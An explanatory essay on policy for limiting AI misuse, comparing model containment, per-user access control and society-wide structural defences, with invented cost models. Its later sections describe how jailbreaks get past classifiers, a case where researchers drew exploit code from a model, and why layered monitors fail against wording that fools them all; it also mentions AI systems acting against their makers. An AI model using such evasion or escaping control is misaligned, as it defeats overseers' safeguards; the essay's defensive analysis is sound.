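# Containing dangerous AI models or changing the conditions of their use: two approaches to limiting misuse

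## Three ways to limit misuse, and how they differ

General-purpose AI systems can write text and code, produce images and answer expert questions in many fields, and people who mean harm can use all of these abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with contributions from more than 100 experts, lists scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent among the well-documented harms. It also reports that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. It is less clear whether AI would help people develop biological weapons, but several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such a weapon.

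People who want to limit misuse disagree about where to intervene. Some would cut off dangerous models or users. Others expect capable AI to spread no matter what anyone does, so they would change the conditions in which everyone uses it to make attempts at misuse fail more often or do less damage. A third approach, between these two, is to control access user by user and request by request.

### Misuse, and the models people misuse

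Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give nearly the same definition and exclude accidents and incompetent use because nobody intends the harm. Harm that a system causes against its operators' wishes is also a separate problem. Some writers use the term more broadly. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay on the limits of safeguards inside models, also covers "nonmalicious misuse", such as cheating by students. Even under the narrow definition, people disagree about what is harmful. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge this and consider only cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful.

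How much anyone can do about misuse depends first on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps them, and users send their requests to a service that the developer runs or licenses. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all free to download. For misuse, the important difference is whether the weights are public. While they are private, the developer can monitor use, block requests, close accounts and fix a fault for everyone at once. Once they are public, users can remove the safeguards. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image model, users could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

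Publication is also irreversible. A website can take down its copy, which deters casual users, but nobody can delete all the copies that people have already saved. Closed models may leak too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Meta's Llama leaked online one week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

### Containment, access control and structural measures

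Containment means withholding or withdrawing a whole model, or shutting out a whole class of users. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model, or a company might refuse all customers from a given country.

Access control screens users and requests so that only some people can use certain capabilities. Companies usually do this with know-your-customer checks and classifiers. In a know-your-customer check, a company verifies who a user is and what they want before granting access. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

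A structural measure changes the conditions in which AI is used, regardless of the user or model. Examples include repairing software flaws faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, meaning changes that reduce harm without changing how far AI capabilities spread. Such measures build resilience, society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harmful uses of AI. Bengio and colleagues list dozens of them but find little concrete evidence on how well most would work against AI-enabled harms, so for now the appeal of these measures rests largely on their record against older threats.

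The families differ fairly well in whether they still work when an attacker switches to another model. A structural measure still hinders the attacker, but a company's identity checks do not, because they guard only that company's service. Containment works only if it also covers the second model. Substitution is a blocked user's move to another account, model or method that serves the same end, and much of the disagreement between the camps is about how often it happens.

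### One phishing campaign, from start to finish

Anderljung and Hazell arrange possible measures along what they call the Misuse Chain. An actor first needs capabilities, some from AI and some from elsewhere (a formula for a toxin is little use without the chemicals). The actor then carries out the misuse, which causes harm by some route, such as a message reaching a victim. Afterwards, other people respond: they punish the actor, compensate the victim or change the rules. Measures can act at any of these stages, but *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter account of the same work, warns that those near the start of the chain tend to block more legitimate use along with the misuse.

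Spear phishing shows how this works. The attacker picks a target, studies them and writes a message that seems to come from somebody they trust, to get a password or a confidential file. This is slow to do by hand. In 2018 researchers built SNAP_R, which used a small neural network to write phishing tweets tailored to each target. In a modest experiment it worked much faster than a human and drew a similar share of clicks, and today's language models write far better than it did. Bernardi and colleagues describe a campaign in which a criminal uses a general-purpose model to generate the messages, gains access to an arms manufacturer's systems and sells what is there to a foreign state.

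Before a scammer sends the first phishing email, the model's developer can decline to release the model (containment), or it can turn away known scammers or run a classifier over requests (access control). But phishing emails read much like marketing emails, so a filter strict enough to stop phishing would also interfere with marketing. Anderljung and Hazell see more promise in looking for patterns over time. A single persuasive email is weak evidence of misuse, but a user who keeps producing them gives the developer a reason to investigate. The target can also make its staff's names and contact details harder to find, which takes away something the attacker needs and doesn't involve AI.

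Once the emails have been sent, the remaining defences are on the recipient's side. Mail software can flag a sender whose address closely resembles one in the target's contact list. This works whether or not a machine wrote the message, which matters because detectors of AI text have performed poorly. One that OpenAI released in 2023 caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. At those rates, if a machine wrote one message in ten, people would have written about three of every four flagged messages. Training helps staff recognise the fraud. If someone still gives up a password, a second login step can make it useless to the thief, and requiring a colleague's approval to open sensitive files limits what the thief can reach from one account.

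If an attacker gets in anyway, a company that has divided its network into separate parts can isolate the infected one, and offline backups let it rebuild without paying a ransom. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest planting false documents among the real ones, so that anyone who buys the stolen files cannot trust them. Finally, unauthorised access to computer networks carries penalties of up to ten years in prison in the United States. Bernardi and colleagues say that punishment works mainly by deterring people from attempting an attack. Rules on who bears a loss also matter. American law limits what a cardholder owes after credit card fraud, which gives banks a reason to invest in security.

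Mail filters, second login steps, backups and prosecutions work equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the email, so they count as structural. Anderljung and Hazell think the most effective measures against spear phishing may be of this kind, although their paper as a whole defends restrictions on AI capabilities. For a model that predicts new toxins, they favor restricting capabilities before anybody has the toxin, because chemical attacks have a vast number of possible targets and can do severe harm.

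### Quarantine and sanitation

Containment is roughly like quarantine, which isolates people who carry or may carry a disease. Structural measures are more like sanitation, such as clean water and sewers, which lowers transmission for everyone. Quarantine works only if the authorities find nearly all the carriers early, while sanitation protects people even from carriers nobody has identified.

Writers on AI have borrowed from medicine in other ways. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the life of a type of AI incident into six phases, like those of an epidemic, and pairs the phases with different policies. In this scheme, a type of incident that was under control can become unmitigated again if a countermeasure stops working. Maharaj (2025), in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, includes quarantine protocols in a list of preparations for AI-related disasters,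 a wider subject than misuse. *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) calls for defensive AI that spots abnormal activity and responds before any human notices. Such a system is closer to sanitation than to quarantine because it protects without confining anyone.

*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the differences between biological risk and AI risk are more compelling than the similarities. For misuse, the most important difference is intent. Germs evolve resistance to drugs through chance and selection, whereas an attacker learns of a ban and plans a way around it. In *Anthropic Park*, Wain-Hobson quotes a case from a misuse report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in September 2026. The company had found users working on a project to make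 the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. It banned all the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities.

The comparison with public health can also overstate how well structural measures work, because attackers act with intent. A town that cleans nine out of ten wells protects most of its people, since nobody looks for the dirty one. Attackers do look for the one server that nobody has repaired, so a structural measure with 90% coverage may give much less than 90% of the protection. Health authorities also want everyone to know their rules, whereas Anderljung and Hazell observe that measures to detect misuse, like speed cameras, often work best when the details stay secret. Finally, isolating a pathogen sacrifices nothing useful, but quarantining a general-purpose model also blocks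 all its legitimate uses.

### Measures that are hard to classify

Logging is the clearest example. A developer that records every request sets a condition of deployment that applies to all customers alike, which makes logging look structural. But the records also let the developer identify suspicious users and close their accounts, and they can help the police trace an attacker afterwards. Anderljung and Hazell describe such measures as ones that amend a misuse, meaning that they leave the attempt possible but make later steps against it easier. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user may send, are similar. They slow everybody down, and they also expose users who keep hitting the cap or open ten accounts to get round it. Both measures work only within the developer's service, since somebody who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no log with its developer and faces no cap. They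 therefore belong with access control, because a user can escape them by switching models.

Changes to the model itself are harder to classify. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups safeguards against biological misuse by function. One category, "capability limitation", covers changes to training or weights that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. A developer who filters virology papers out of the training data doesn't distinguish between users or withhold the model, but does something like containing a single capability. Unlike a filter on requests, this can still work to some degree after the weights are published, although a determined user may be able to train the knowledge back in.

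DNA screening is hard to classify for a different reason. For the seller of DNA, it is access control, because it involves checking customers. In relation to AI, it is structural, because it applies whichever model, if any, the customer consulted. Anderljung and Hazell put the screening of chemical orders at the capabilities stage of their chain, beside restrictions on models, while Bernardi and colleagues count limits on key materials as adaptation. Bengio and colleagues list DNA screening under resilience and note that their categories overlap. An author who favors restrictions on capabilities and one who favors adaptation may therefore be recommending the same law.

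### A simple model of harm

Some arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that

harm = attempts × share with the capability × chance of success × damage per success.

All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts at misuse a year, and 500 of them are made by people who have the AI capability they need. If 2% of those 500 attempts succeed and each success does 10 units of damage, there are 10 successes and 100 units of damage a year.

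| Case (all figures invented) | Equipped attempts | Chance of success | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 500 | 2% | 100 |
| Ban removes 90% of access, no substitution | 50 | 2% | 10 |
| Same ban, 70% of those blocked find a substitute | 365 | 2% | 73 |
| Structural measure halves success | 500 | 1% | 50 |
| Ban with 70% substitution, plus structural measure | 365 | 1% | 36.5 |

The ban blocks 450 of the 500 equipped attempts, which prevents nine tenths of the harm if none of the people blocked find a substitute. If 70% of them do, 315 attempts go ahead anyway, and the ban prevents only about a quarter of the harm. If *s* is the share of blocked people who find a substitute, harm after the ban is 10 + 90*s*, which equals the structural measure's 50 when *s* is about 44%. The ban does better than the structural measure only when *s* is below that level.

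The break-even point depends on the assumptions. The table treats a substitute as equal to the original, but often it will be worse. If the people who switch succeed only 1% of the time, harm after the ban with 70% substitution falls to 41.5, below the 50 under structural measures. Structural measures can also become less effective. If attackers find new methods and regain half of the success they lost, harm rises from 50 to 75.

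A larger simplification is the assumption that people without the AI capability do no harm. In practice they have older tools, and AI adds uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with using those tools. If unaided attempts succeed 1% of the time, total harm starts at 150, and the ban reduces it only to 105 even with no substitution, because the people it blocks continue with older tools. A structural measure that halves everyone's chance of success reduces it to 75. The case for restricting the model is therefore stronger when the uplift is larger.

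*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this calculation to nine kinds of cyberattack, using four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the method in general form. The method starts from a baseline with little or no AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change as AI systems score higher on tests of hacking skill, and language models simulate experts to cover more scenarios. With the systems of 2025, estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor drove the increase.

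Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the spread of the answers suggests why. The nine human experts, who estimated one scenario, disagreed much more about quantities, such as how many people would attack and how often, than about probabilities of success. If that holds more widely, the benefit of keeping people away from a model is harder to estimate than the benefit of making their attacks fail.

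Most disputes between the camps concern one or two of the factors. The dispute over how long a restriction lasts is about whether the share of people with the capability stays low for years or for months. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, and wants society to use it to lower the other factors. The effect of banning a user or withdrawing a model depends on substitution. Access control also limits the share, person by person, and may reduce the number of attempts, since people whose identity a company has checked have more to lose.

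In cybersecurity the share and the chance of success are linked, because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. Suppose a ban slowed defenders enough for attacks to succeed 3% of the time instead of 2%. With 70% substitution, harm would then be 109.5, which is worse than no ban. For biological and chemical weapons, the argument is mainly about success: whether the physical steps of getting materials and making the agent would stop someone whom a model had already advised. It is also about damage, since one success could outweigh thousands of failures, which makes an average of little use to a planner. Much fraud, many influence campaigns and many faked intimate images need no frontier model, so the share is already high and the useful arguments are about attempts, success and damage. The formula leaves out the honest users whom a ban turns away and the money that companies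 and public bodies spend on defences. Disputes over who should bear these burdens can be as bitter as any over the factors in the formula.

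## The case for containment

The case for keeping dangerous models away from dangerous people rests on four claims. One attack could kill a very large number of people, somebody will eventually attempt one, and defences are not ready. Few organisations can build the most capable models, so a government knows where to intervene.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, defend all four. Their example of an attempt is the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group could do far more damage with an AI system to advise it on making and spreading a pathogen, because a pathogen reproduces and a small release can grow into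 a pandemic.

Some invented figures show why the size of the harm matters so much. Suppose 1,000 groups would each have a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of starting a pandemic that kills a million people, if they had a capable enough model. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, although in 99 years out of 100 no such pandemic starts. A ban that 70% of the groups get round still prevents 3,000 of those deaths. Even a ban that most groups evade may therefore be worth large sacrifices, and a decade without a pandemic would be little evidence about the danger. The example doesn't show that a ban works better than a structural measure, since both cut the same total by some percentage.

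Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it favors attackers but the harm stays local, they call the matter debatable. They would limit its spread only if it favors attackers and the harm can grow to a catastrophe. They put biological weapons in this category because treatments take much longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. They also include attacks on critical infrastructure, where operators may leave software unpatched for years because a plant cannot stop running or the supplier has gone out of business. They exclude attacks on software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser.

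The test is easier to apply to a use than to a model, because the same general-purpose model may help Google repair Chrome and help an intruder get into a water plant. The test has no rule for weighing the benefit against the harm. But even opponents of containment accept much of the claim about defences. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, write in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and face real risk.

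### Chips, weights and safeguards

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a three-part nonproliferation plan aimed at "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states.

Compute security means treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and knowing where each one is. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records, aided by tamper-evident cameras, and satellite images would reveal undeclared data centres. New firmware, the low-level code that runs a chip's hardware, could add checks on the chip itself. A chip could exchange signals with several landmarks and use the delays to calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. It could also require a new cryptographic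 permit at intervals and stop working without one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect firmware to reduce smuggling but not end it.

These measures would hinder a pariah state or a rich terrorist group that wanted to assemble its own computing cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues justify the focus on chips by citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. That is good evidence that chips limit who can make a leading model. But the measures would do little about somebody who downloads a finished model, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

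Information security protects a model's weights and the research ideas behind them. Companies would give access to the weights only to staff who need it, vet those staff and layer their defences so that no single failure exposes anything. Governments would share what they know about hackers' methods. These measures are meant to stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and insiders who might leak a model out of conviction. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible to keep out the most capable states. Trying to do so could take years and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues worry less about theft by a superpower than about publication, which would make a model available to everyone. They therefore propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skills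 of an expert virologist.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "AI security" for measures that apply to models already in service, mostly access controls. Besides using filters and identity checks, developers would train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt it when its internal processing involves weapons. A vetted virologist could still get help that an anonymous newcomer could not. These measures are meant to stop malicious customers who have neither chips nor stolen weights and simply open an account. Hendrycks and colleagues would have governments test the safeguards and presume developers partly liable when misuse of their systems causes grave harm. They prefer this to licensing because good practice changes every year.

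The agreement on publication probably matters most against terrorists, since nobody needs to steal weights or get past a filter once a model is public. The agreement would have to bind every country with a leading laboratory, and *America should not imprison frontier AI*, a Mint editorial from summer 2026, notes that most of China's top models are open-weight.

### Broader and more drastic versions

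Suleyman (2024), a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses "containment" more broadly in *Containment for AI*. He means a set of technical, cultural, legal and political controls that reinforce one another, including licences, audits, treaties and the recruitment of critics into AI companies. He would keep only a few things, such as an engineered pathogen, sealed off completely. The aim is to keep society able to refuse a technology as a last resort.

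Suleyman starts from the fact that useful technologies spread, which critics usually cite against containment. Europe had one printing press when Gutenberg built his in the 1440s and about 1,000 of them fifty years later. Suleyman concludes that no single control can be enough, so containment has to work at every level. That is sensible, but it makes his proposal hard to test, because almost any policy on AI would count as part of it. He also wants containment to deal with the consequences of spread, so he counts some structural measures as containment.

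The American journalist Derek Thompson makes a more drastic argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He begins by praising "AI as Normal Technology", the 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, the car and the internet. They consider it normal for attackers and defenders to race each other and reach a new balance without destroying the world. Thompson finds that ordinary economic growth and low unemployment fit this view so far. He then considers what follows if it is wrong. Models that build better models could develop dangerous abilities faster than laws and institutions can respond, and no earlier technology improved itself.

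Thompson's case for government action depends on emergence, the appearance of abilities that even a model's developers did not expect. Regulators cannot write a rule for each hazard if they cannot list the hazards in advance, so control over release is one of the few tools left. Thompson writes that he can understand a plan that "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep products off the market as too dangerous, and he concludes that AI is abnormal. He leaves the regulations vague. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan treat a measure as more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens companies instead of culprits, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

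A month earlier, Thompson (2026), in *The AI Vibe Shift Has Officially Arrived*, had described a case of containment. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because its safeguards seemed inadequate for a model so good at hacking, and gave it to a few companies, including Microsoft and Apple, so they could find and repair flaws. The case supports Thompson's claim that abilities can arrive before the means to control them, but gives less support to the claim that nobody can predict them. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, points out in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that Mythos was about on trend for its size and computing power, and that people had forecast such hacking skills for years.

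A forecast that hacking will improve doesn't identify which model will become dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers train a model for months and then examine it to discover what it can do. This is a reason to test every model before release, but a ban is justified only if a test has found something no safeguard could handle. Ball rejects a licensing regime because he thinks no single body could cover so wide a range of risks, though he also thinks that leaving the companies alone is unlikely to work.

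### What could play the part of enriched uranium

A state that has the design for a nuclear weapon still can't build one without enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are hard to make, inspectors can measure them, and each bomb uses up its own supply. Two things could play the same role for AI.

| Property | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Weights of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to make | Yes | Yes | Yes |
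| Hard to copy once made | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspectors can count it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each new attack uses it up | Yes | No | No |
| Peaceful uses | Some, mainly in reactors | Very many | Very many |

Hendrycks and colleagues choose chips as the thing to control, since few companies can produce them and most of the computing power is in large data centres. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to uranium. The core techniques are well known and adversaries can match leading models within months, so any control regime would constantly erode. Controlling chips also limits making models much more than using them, so it helps against terrorists only while every laboratory with a dangerous enough model keeps the weights private. A failure of control can also spread further with AI than with nuclear weapons, because uranium smuggled for one bomb can make only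 that bomb, whereas a single leak of weights can equip everyone who wants them.

Kapoor and Narayanan note that the nuclear regime also required inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Suleyman adds that accidents and near misses make nuclear weapons at best a partial exception to the rule that technologies spread. Hendrycks and colleagues find the record more encouraging, and think China might guard its AI chips for the same reason that the United States helped secure uranium and chemical weapons in the former Soviet Union: neither country gained if terrorists got them. Ferguson (2026), writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June 2026, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. An agreement to keep dangerous AI from terrorists would require less of them, since neither would have to give up a model for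 its own use.

### Terrorists, rival states and loss of control

A containment measure that protects against one threat may do nothing about another, but people often defend containment as a single answer to terrorists, rival states and AI systems that escape human control. Of these three threats, only terrorism is misuse by small groups.

The dispute over chip exports, for example, is about the balance of power. In December 2025 President Trump announced that his administration would license sales of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips, and former officials protested that he was arming a rival. According to the Brookings article *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, the critics' worries depend on whether AI far beyond human ability is close. The United States could sell chips to a Chinese data centre whose owner and location are publicly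 known and still keep them from terrorists, though the sale may help China catch up. Refusing the sale could slow China down, but a terrorist could still download whatever Chinese laboratories publish.

Loss of control calls for different measures. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) discusses systems that act against their makers' wishes and models that build their successors. Keeping weights secret does not stop a system from misbehaving inside the company that owns it. People can also worry about misuse without worrying about loss of control. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rejects the idea that AI systems are about to act on motives of their own, yet accepts that criminals and other non-state actors could do terrible damage with them. The two concerns overlap when someone deliberately releases an agent without safeguards and tells it to spread, because this misuse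 may produce a system that nobody can stop. Hendrycks and colleagues class this case as loss of control but propose nonproliferation as the response.

### What its defenders concede, and what would defeat it

Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent defense against malicious use", and that it is valuable because it gives society time to become more resilient. Suleyman calls containment a first step. In *Locked Down*, Leicht explains why security officials find the free spread of AI untenable. He expects open models on consumer hardware to eventually pose today's frontier risks unless someone intervenes, but adds that many people find the likely interventions almost as appalling as the risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes that some government action will be necessary. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also admits that such action can destroy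 economic value, coerce sceptics who may turn out to be right, or worsen the problem it was meant to solve.

If containment only delays misuse, its value depends on what people do during the delay. A group willing to wait can attack as soon as an equivalent model becomes public, and the delay will have protected nobody unless defences have improved by then. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricted access may help in the short run, but they fear that governments will restrict models and neglect defences. A breakthrough that made training cheap could then suddenly make the restrictions ineffective. Toner makes the related objection that the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling.

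The case for containment would fail if freely available models caught up with restricted ones before defenders could use the delay. Mint's editorial predicts that restrictions on a model like Mythos would give defenders "months, or a year at most", and reports that GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, already matched the best American models of the previous generation. A few months may be enough to repair a widely used program, but probably not to replace a water utility's control systems. The editorial also warns that holding back several generations would make the eventual release more disruptive, because society adapts best to gradual change.

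The case for containment would fail for a particular hazard if the model turned out to help defenders more than attackers, since Hendrycks and colleagues' test would then favor wide release. If novices with a fully cooperative model still could not grow or spread a pathogen, keeping the model from them would prevent few deaths, although keeping it from trained biologists might matter. Evidence that some people evade the controls would not be enough to defeat the case, because a single pandemic could do so much harm.

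## The case for controlling access by user and by request

Supporters of access control think a developer can usually stop attackers without withholding a model from everyone else. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can decide what each user may do with it and change those permissions later.

### Using a model without holding a copy

The approach got its name from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). AI researchers who worried about misuse had mostly discussed what to publish and what to keep secret. Shevlane argues that selective publication cannot separate good uses from bad ones, because a model is a kind of "how to" information that only people with enough knowledge can use, and they can use it for anything. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code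 needed to generate replies. Some users then couldn't generate any, while others found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot.

But people can use a tool without having its design. Under structured access, users interact with a model indirectly, typically through the developer's own service. Shevlane divides the necessary controls into two kinds. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. The developer can build them into the software, for instance by not training the model in a dangerous skill, or into its procedures, for instance by vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or making their own version without the use controls. A cap on requests can serve both purposes, since it also makes it harder to train an imitation on the model's answers.

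OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of structured access. The company treated some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, as generally safe. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could also change the rules as it learned more. This flexibility is probably the best argument for structured access, because developers are bad at predicting how people will use a model.

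### Misuse prevented and use lost

Nearly every measure against misuse also hinders some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and assess it by multiplying two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

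The "effect" is the fraction of the harm or value that the measure removes when it catches something. The product of the two ratios is the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost. If the product is above 1, the measure does more good than damage, not counting the cost of running it.

As an invented example, suppose people send a model 1,000,000 legitimate requests a month, each worth 1 unit, and 1,000 harmful ones, each doing 500 units of damage. The Value Ratio is 0.5, so the model does twice as much good as harm. Suppose also that blocking a request removes all of its harm or value.

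| Measure (all figures invented) | Misuses caught | Uses wrongly caught | Harm prevented | Value lost | Product of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | 100% | 100% | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
| Filter, misuse easy to recognise | 80% | 4% | 400,000 | 40,000 | 10 |
| Filter, misuse looks like ordinary use | 60% | 30% | 300,000 | 300,000 | 1 |
| Very narrow filter | 10% | 0.1% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 |

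Withdrawal affects all users equally, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and it is worthwhile only if the model does more harm than good. The first filter does much better, even though about 98% of the requests it blocks (40,000 of 40,800) are legitimate. When misuse is rare and very harmful, a filter can be worth having even if nearly all its alarms are false.

The narrow filter has the best score, but it lets through 90% of the harm, and its net benefit is 49,000 units, compared with 360,000 for the first filter. Although the product is a good test of whether a measure is worth having, it is therefore a poor way to choose between two measures that pass.

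If three quarters of the blocked attackers do the same damage with another model, the first filter's Targetedness Ratio falls from 10 to 2.5. If a weaker model then answers the blocked honest users, and its answers are worth half as much to them as the original model's, the ratio rises to 5.

### A separate service for biology

Jailbreaks are a problem for any such filter. In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that a company can prevent catastrophes even if all of its models can be jailbroken. His proposal relies on the assumption that the likely bioterrorists are a small team without top expertise, who would need the equivalent of many hours of advice. Getting that advice would take hundreds or thousands of requests, each of which would give the company a chance to catch them.

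The company would first remove virology and synthetic biology from its main model's training data, and check that the model knows little about them. It would then train a second version on the removed material and offer it as a separate service. Customers would have to submit something like a passport, which would make it harder to hold several accounts and easier for the police to find an offender. They might pay five times the normal price, to cover the cost of the safeguards and discourage people from using the biology service when the ordinary one would do.

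A group of AI monitors would then check the requests and answers. Some would receive only the request, others only the answer, and others a paraphrase, so wording that fools one monitor may not fool the rest. Human experts would review the most suspicious cases. The company would ban anyone who tried to jailbreak the service. It would also ban anyone it caught planning an attack and refer them to the FBI.

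Greenblatt's arithmetic shows why monitoring can work even if the monitors are fairly unreliable. Suppose an attack takes 100 requests and the system has a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance that all 100 get through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the system catches 99.4% of attackers before they finish. If the attack took only 10 requests, it would catch about 40%. Greenblatt recognises that a few excellent answers might be enough for an attack, although he doubts it. A commenter on his post argues that this will become more likely once models are better than human experts.

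The calculation also treats each request as an independent chance of detection, but an attacker who finds wording that fools all the monitors once may be able to fool them every time. If one attacker in ten could do this, the system would catch at most 90% of attackers, however many requests an attack took. Greenblatt proposes a test aimed at this weakness. Teams of biologists and AI experts who know the general design would try to make about 50 varied bioterrorism requests, and the service would pass only if they were very likely to be caught. If more than 200 people try, one of them may well succeed by chance, so he also proposes shutting the service down or restricting it considerably if more than three investigations are open at once.

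Hacking doesn't allow the same separation, because the main model will probably be capable of it whatever the company does. The company would have to monitor its main service, possibly without knowing who its customers are. Greenblatt thought it could tolerate missing more harmful requests there, since thousands of people already hack for a living and AI would mainly make their work cheaper. He suggested that keeping damage below $100 million might only require keeping harmful requests below 100,000. He was writing about the period of GPT-4 and Claude 2, and his estimate now looks too optimistic. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one test Mythos took 31 minutes to write a program that exploits a known flaw in the core of Windows.

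### One model in two forms

After withholding its earlier Mythos model, Anthropic released one model in two forms on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend both until the start of July.

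Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the cybersecurity classifiers check both what the user asks and what the model produces. They block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws in a program, which an attacker or a defender might make. They also block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls this additional blocking a safety margin.

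The margin exists because classifiers make mistakes. It has the classifier block some harmless material close to the point where harm begins, so that a small error lets through only something harmless. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users, because it wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

When the classifiers block a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. According to VKTR, this applies to some requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a new model on another's answers), and happened in under 5% of sessions on average at launch. The rate is presumably much higher for people who work in security. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the wide margin catches more legitimate uses, while the transfer to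 Opus 4.8 reduces the loss from each one. An attacker can still get whatever help Opus 4.8 will give, so the arrangement restricts access only to abilities that Fable 5 has and the older model lacks.

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak reaches the safety margin, or sometimes the ambiguous area, but not the clearly harmful behaviour. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and the company usually rates its severity as low to moderate. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. By 30 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune.

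Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with several other companies. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far beyond existing tools it takes the user, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion explains why Anthropic considered one jailbreak, found by Amazon researchers, to be minor. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit, but every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

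Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Honest programmers got worse service because of a bypass that had given attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic says it will reduce these errors, and at launch it already expected to divert fewer harmless requests over time. Most of the evidence on the safeguards comes from Anthropic, though the company reports that government researchers tested both the old and new versions and found them extraordinarily strong.

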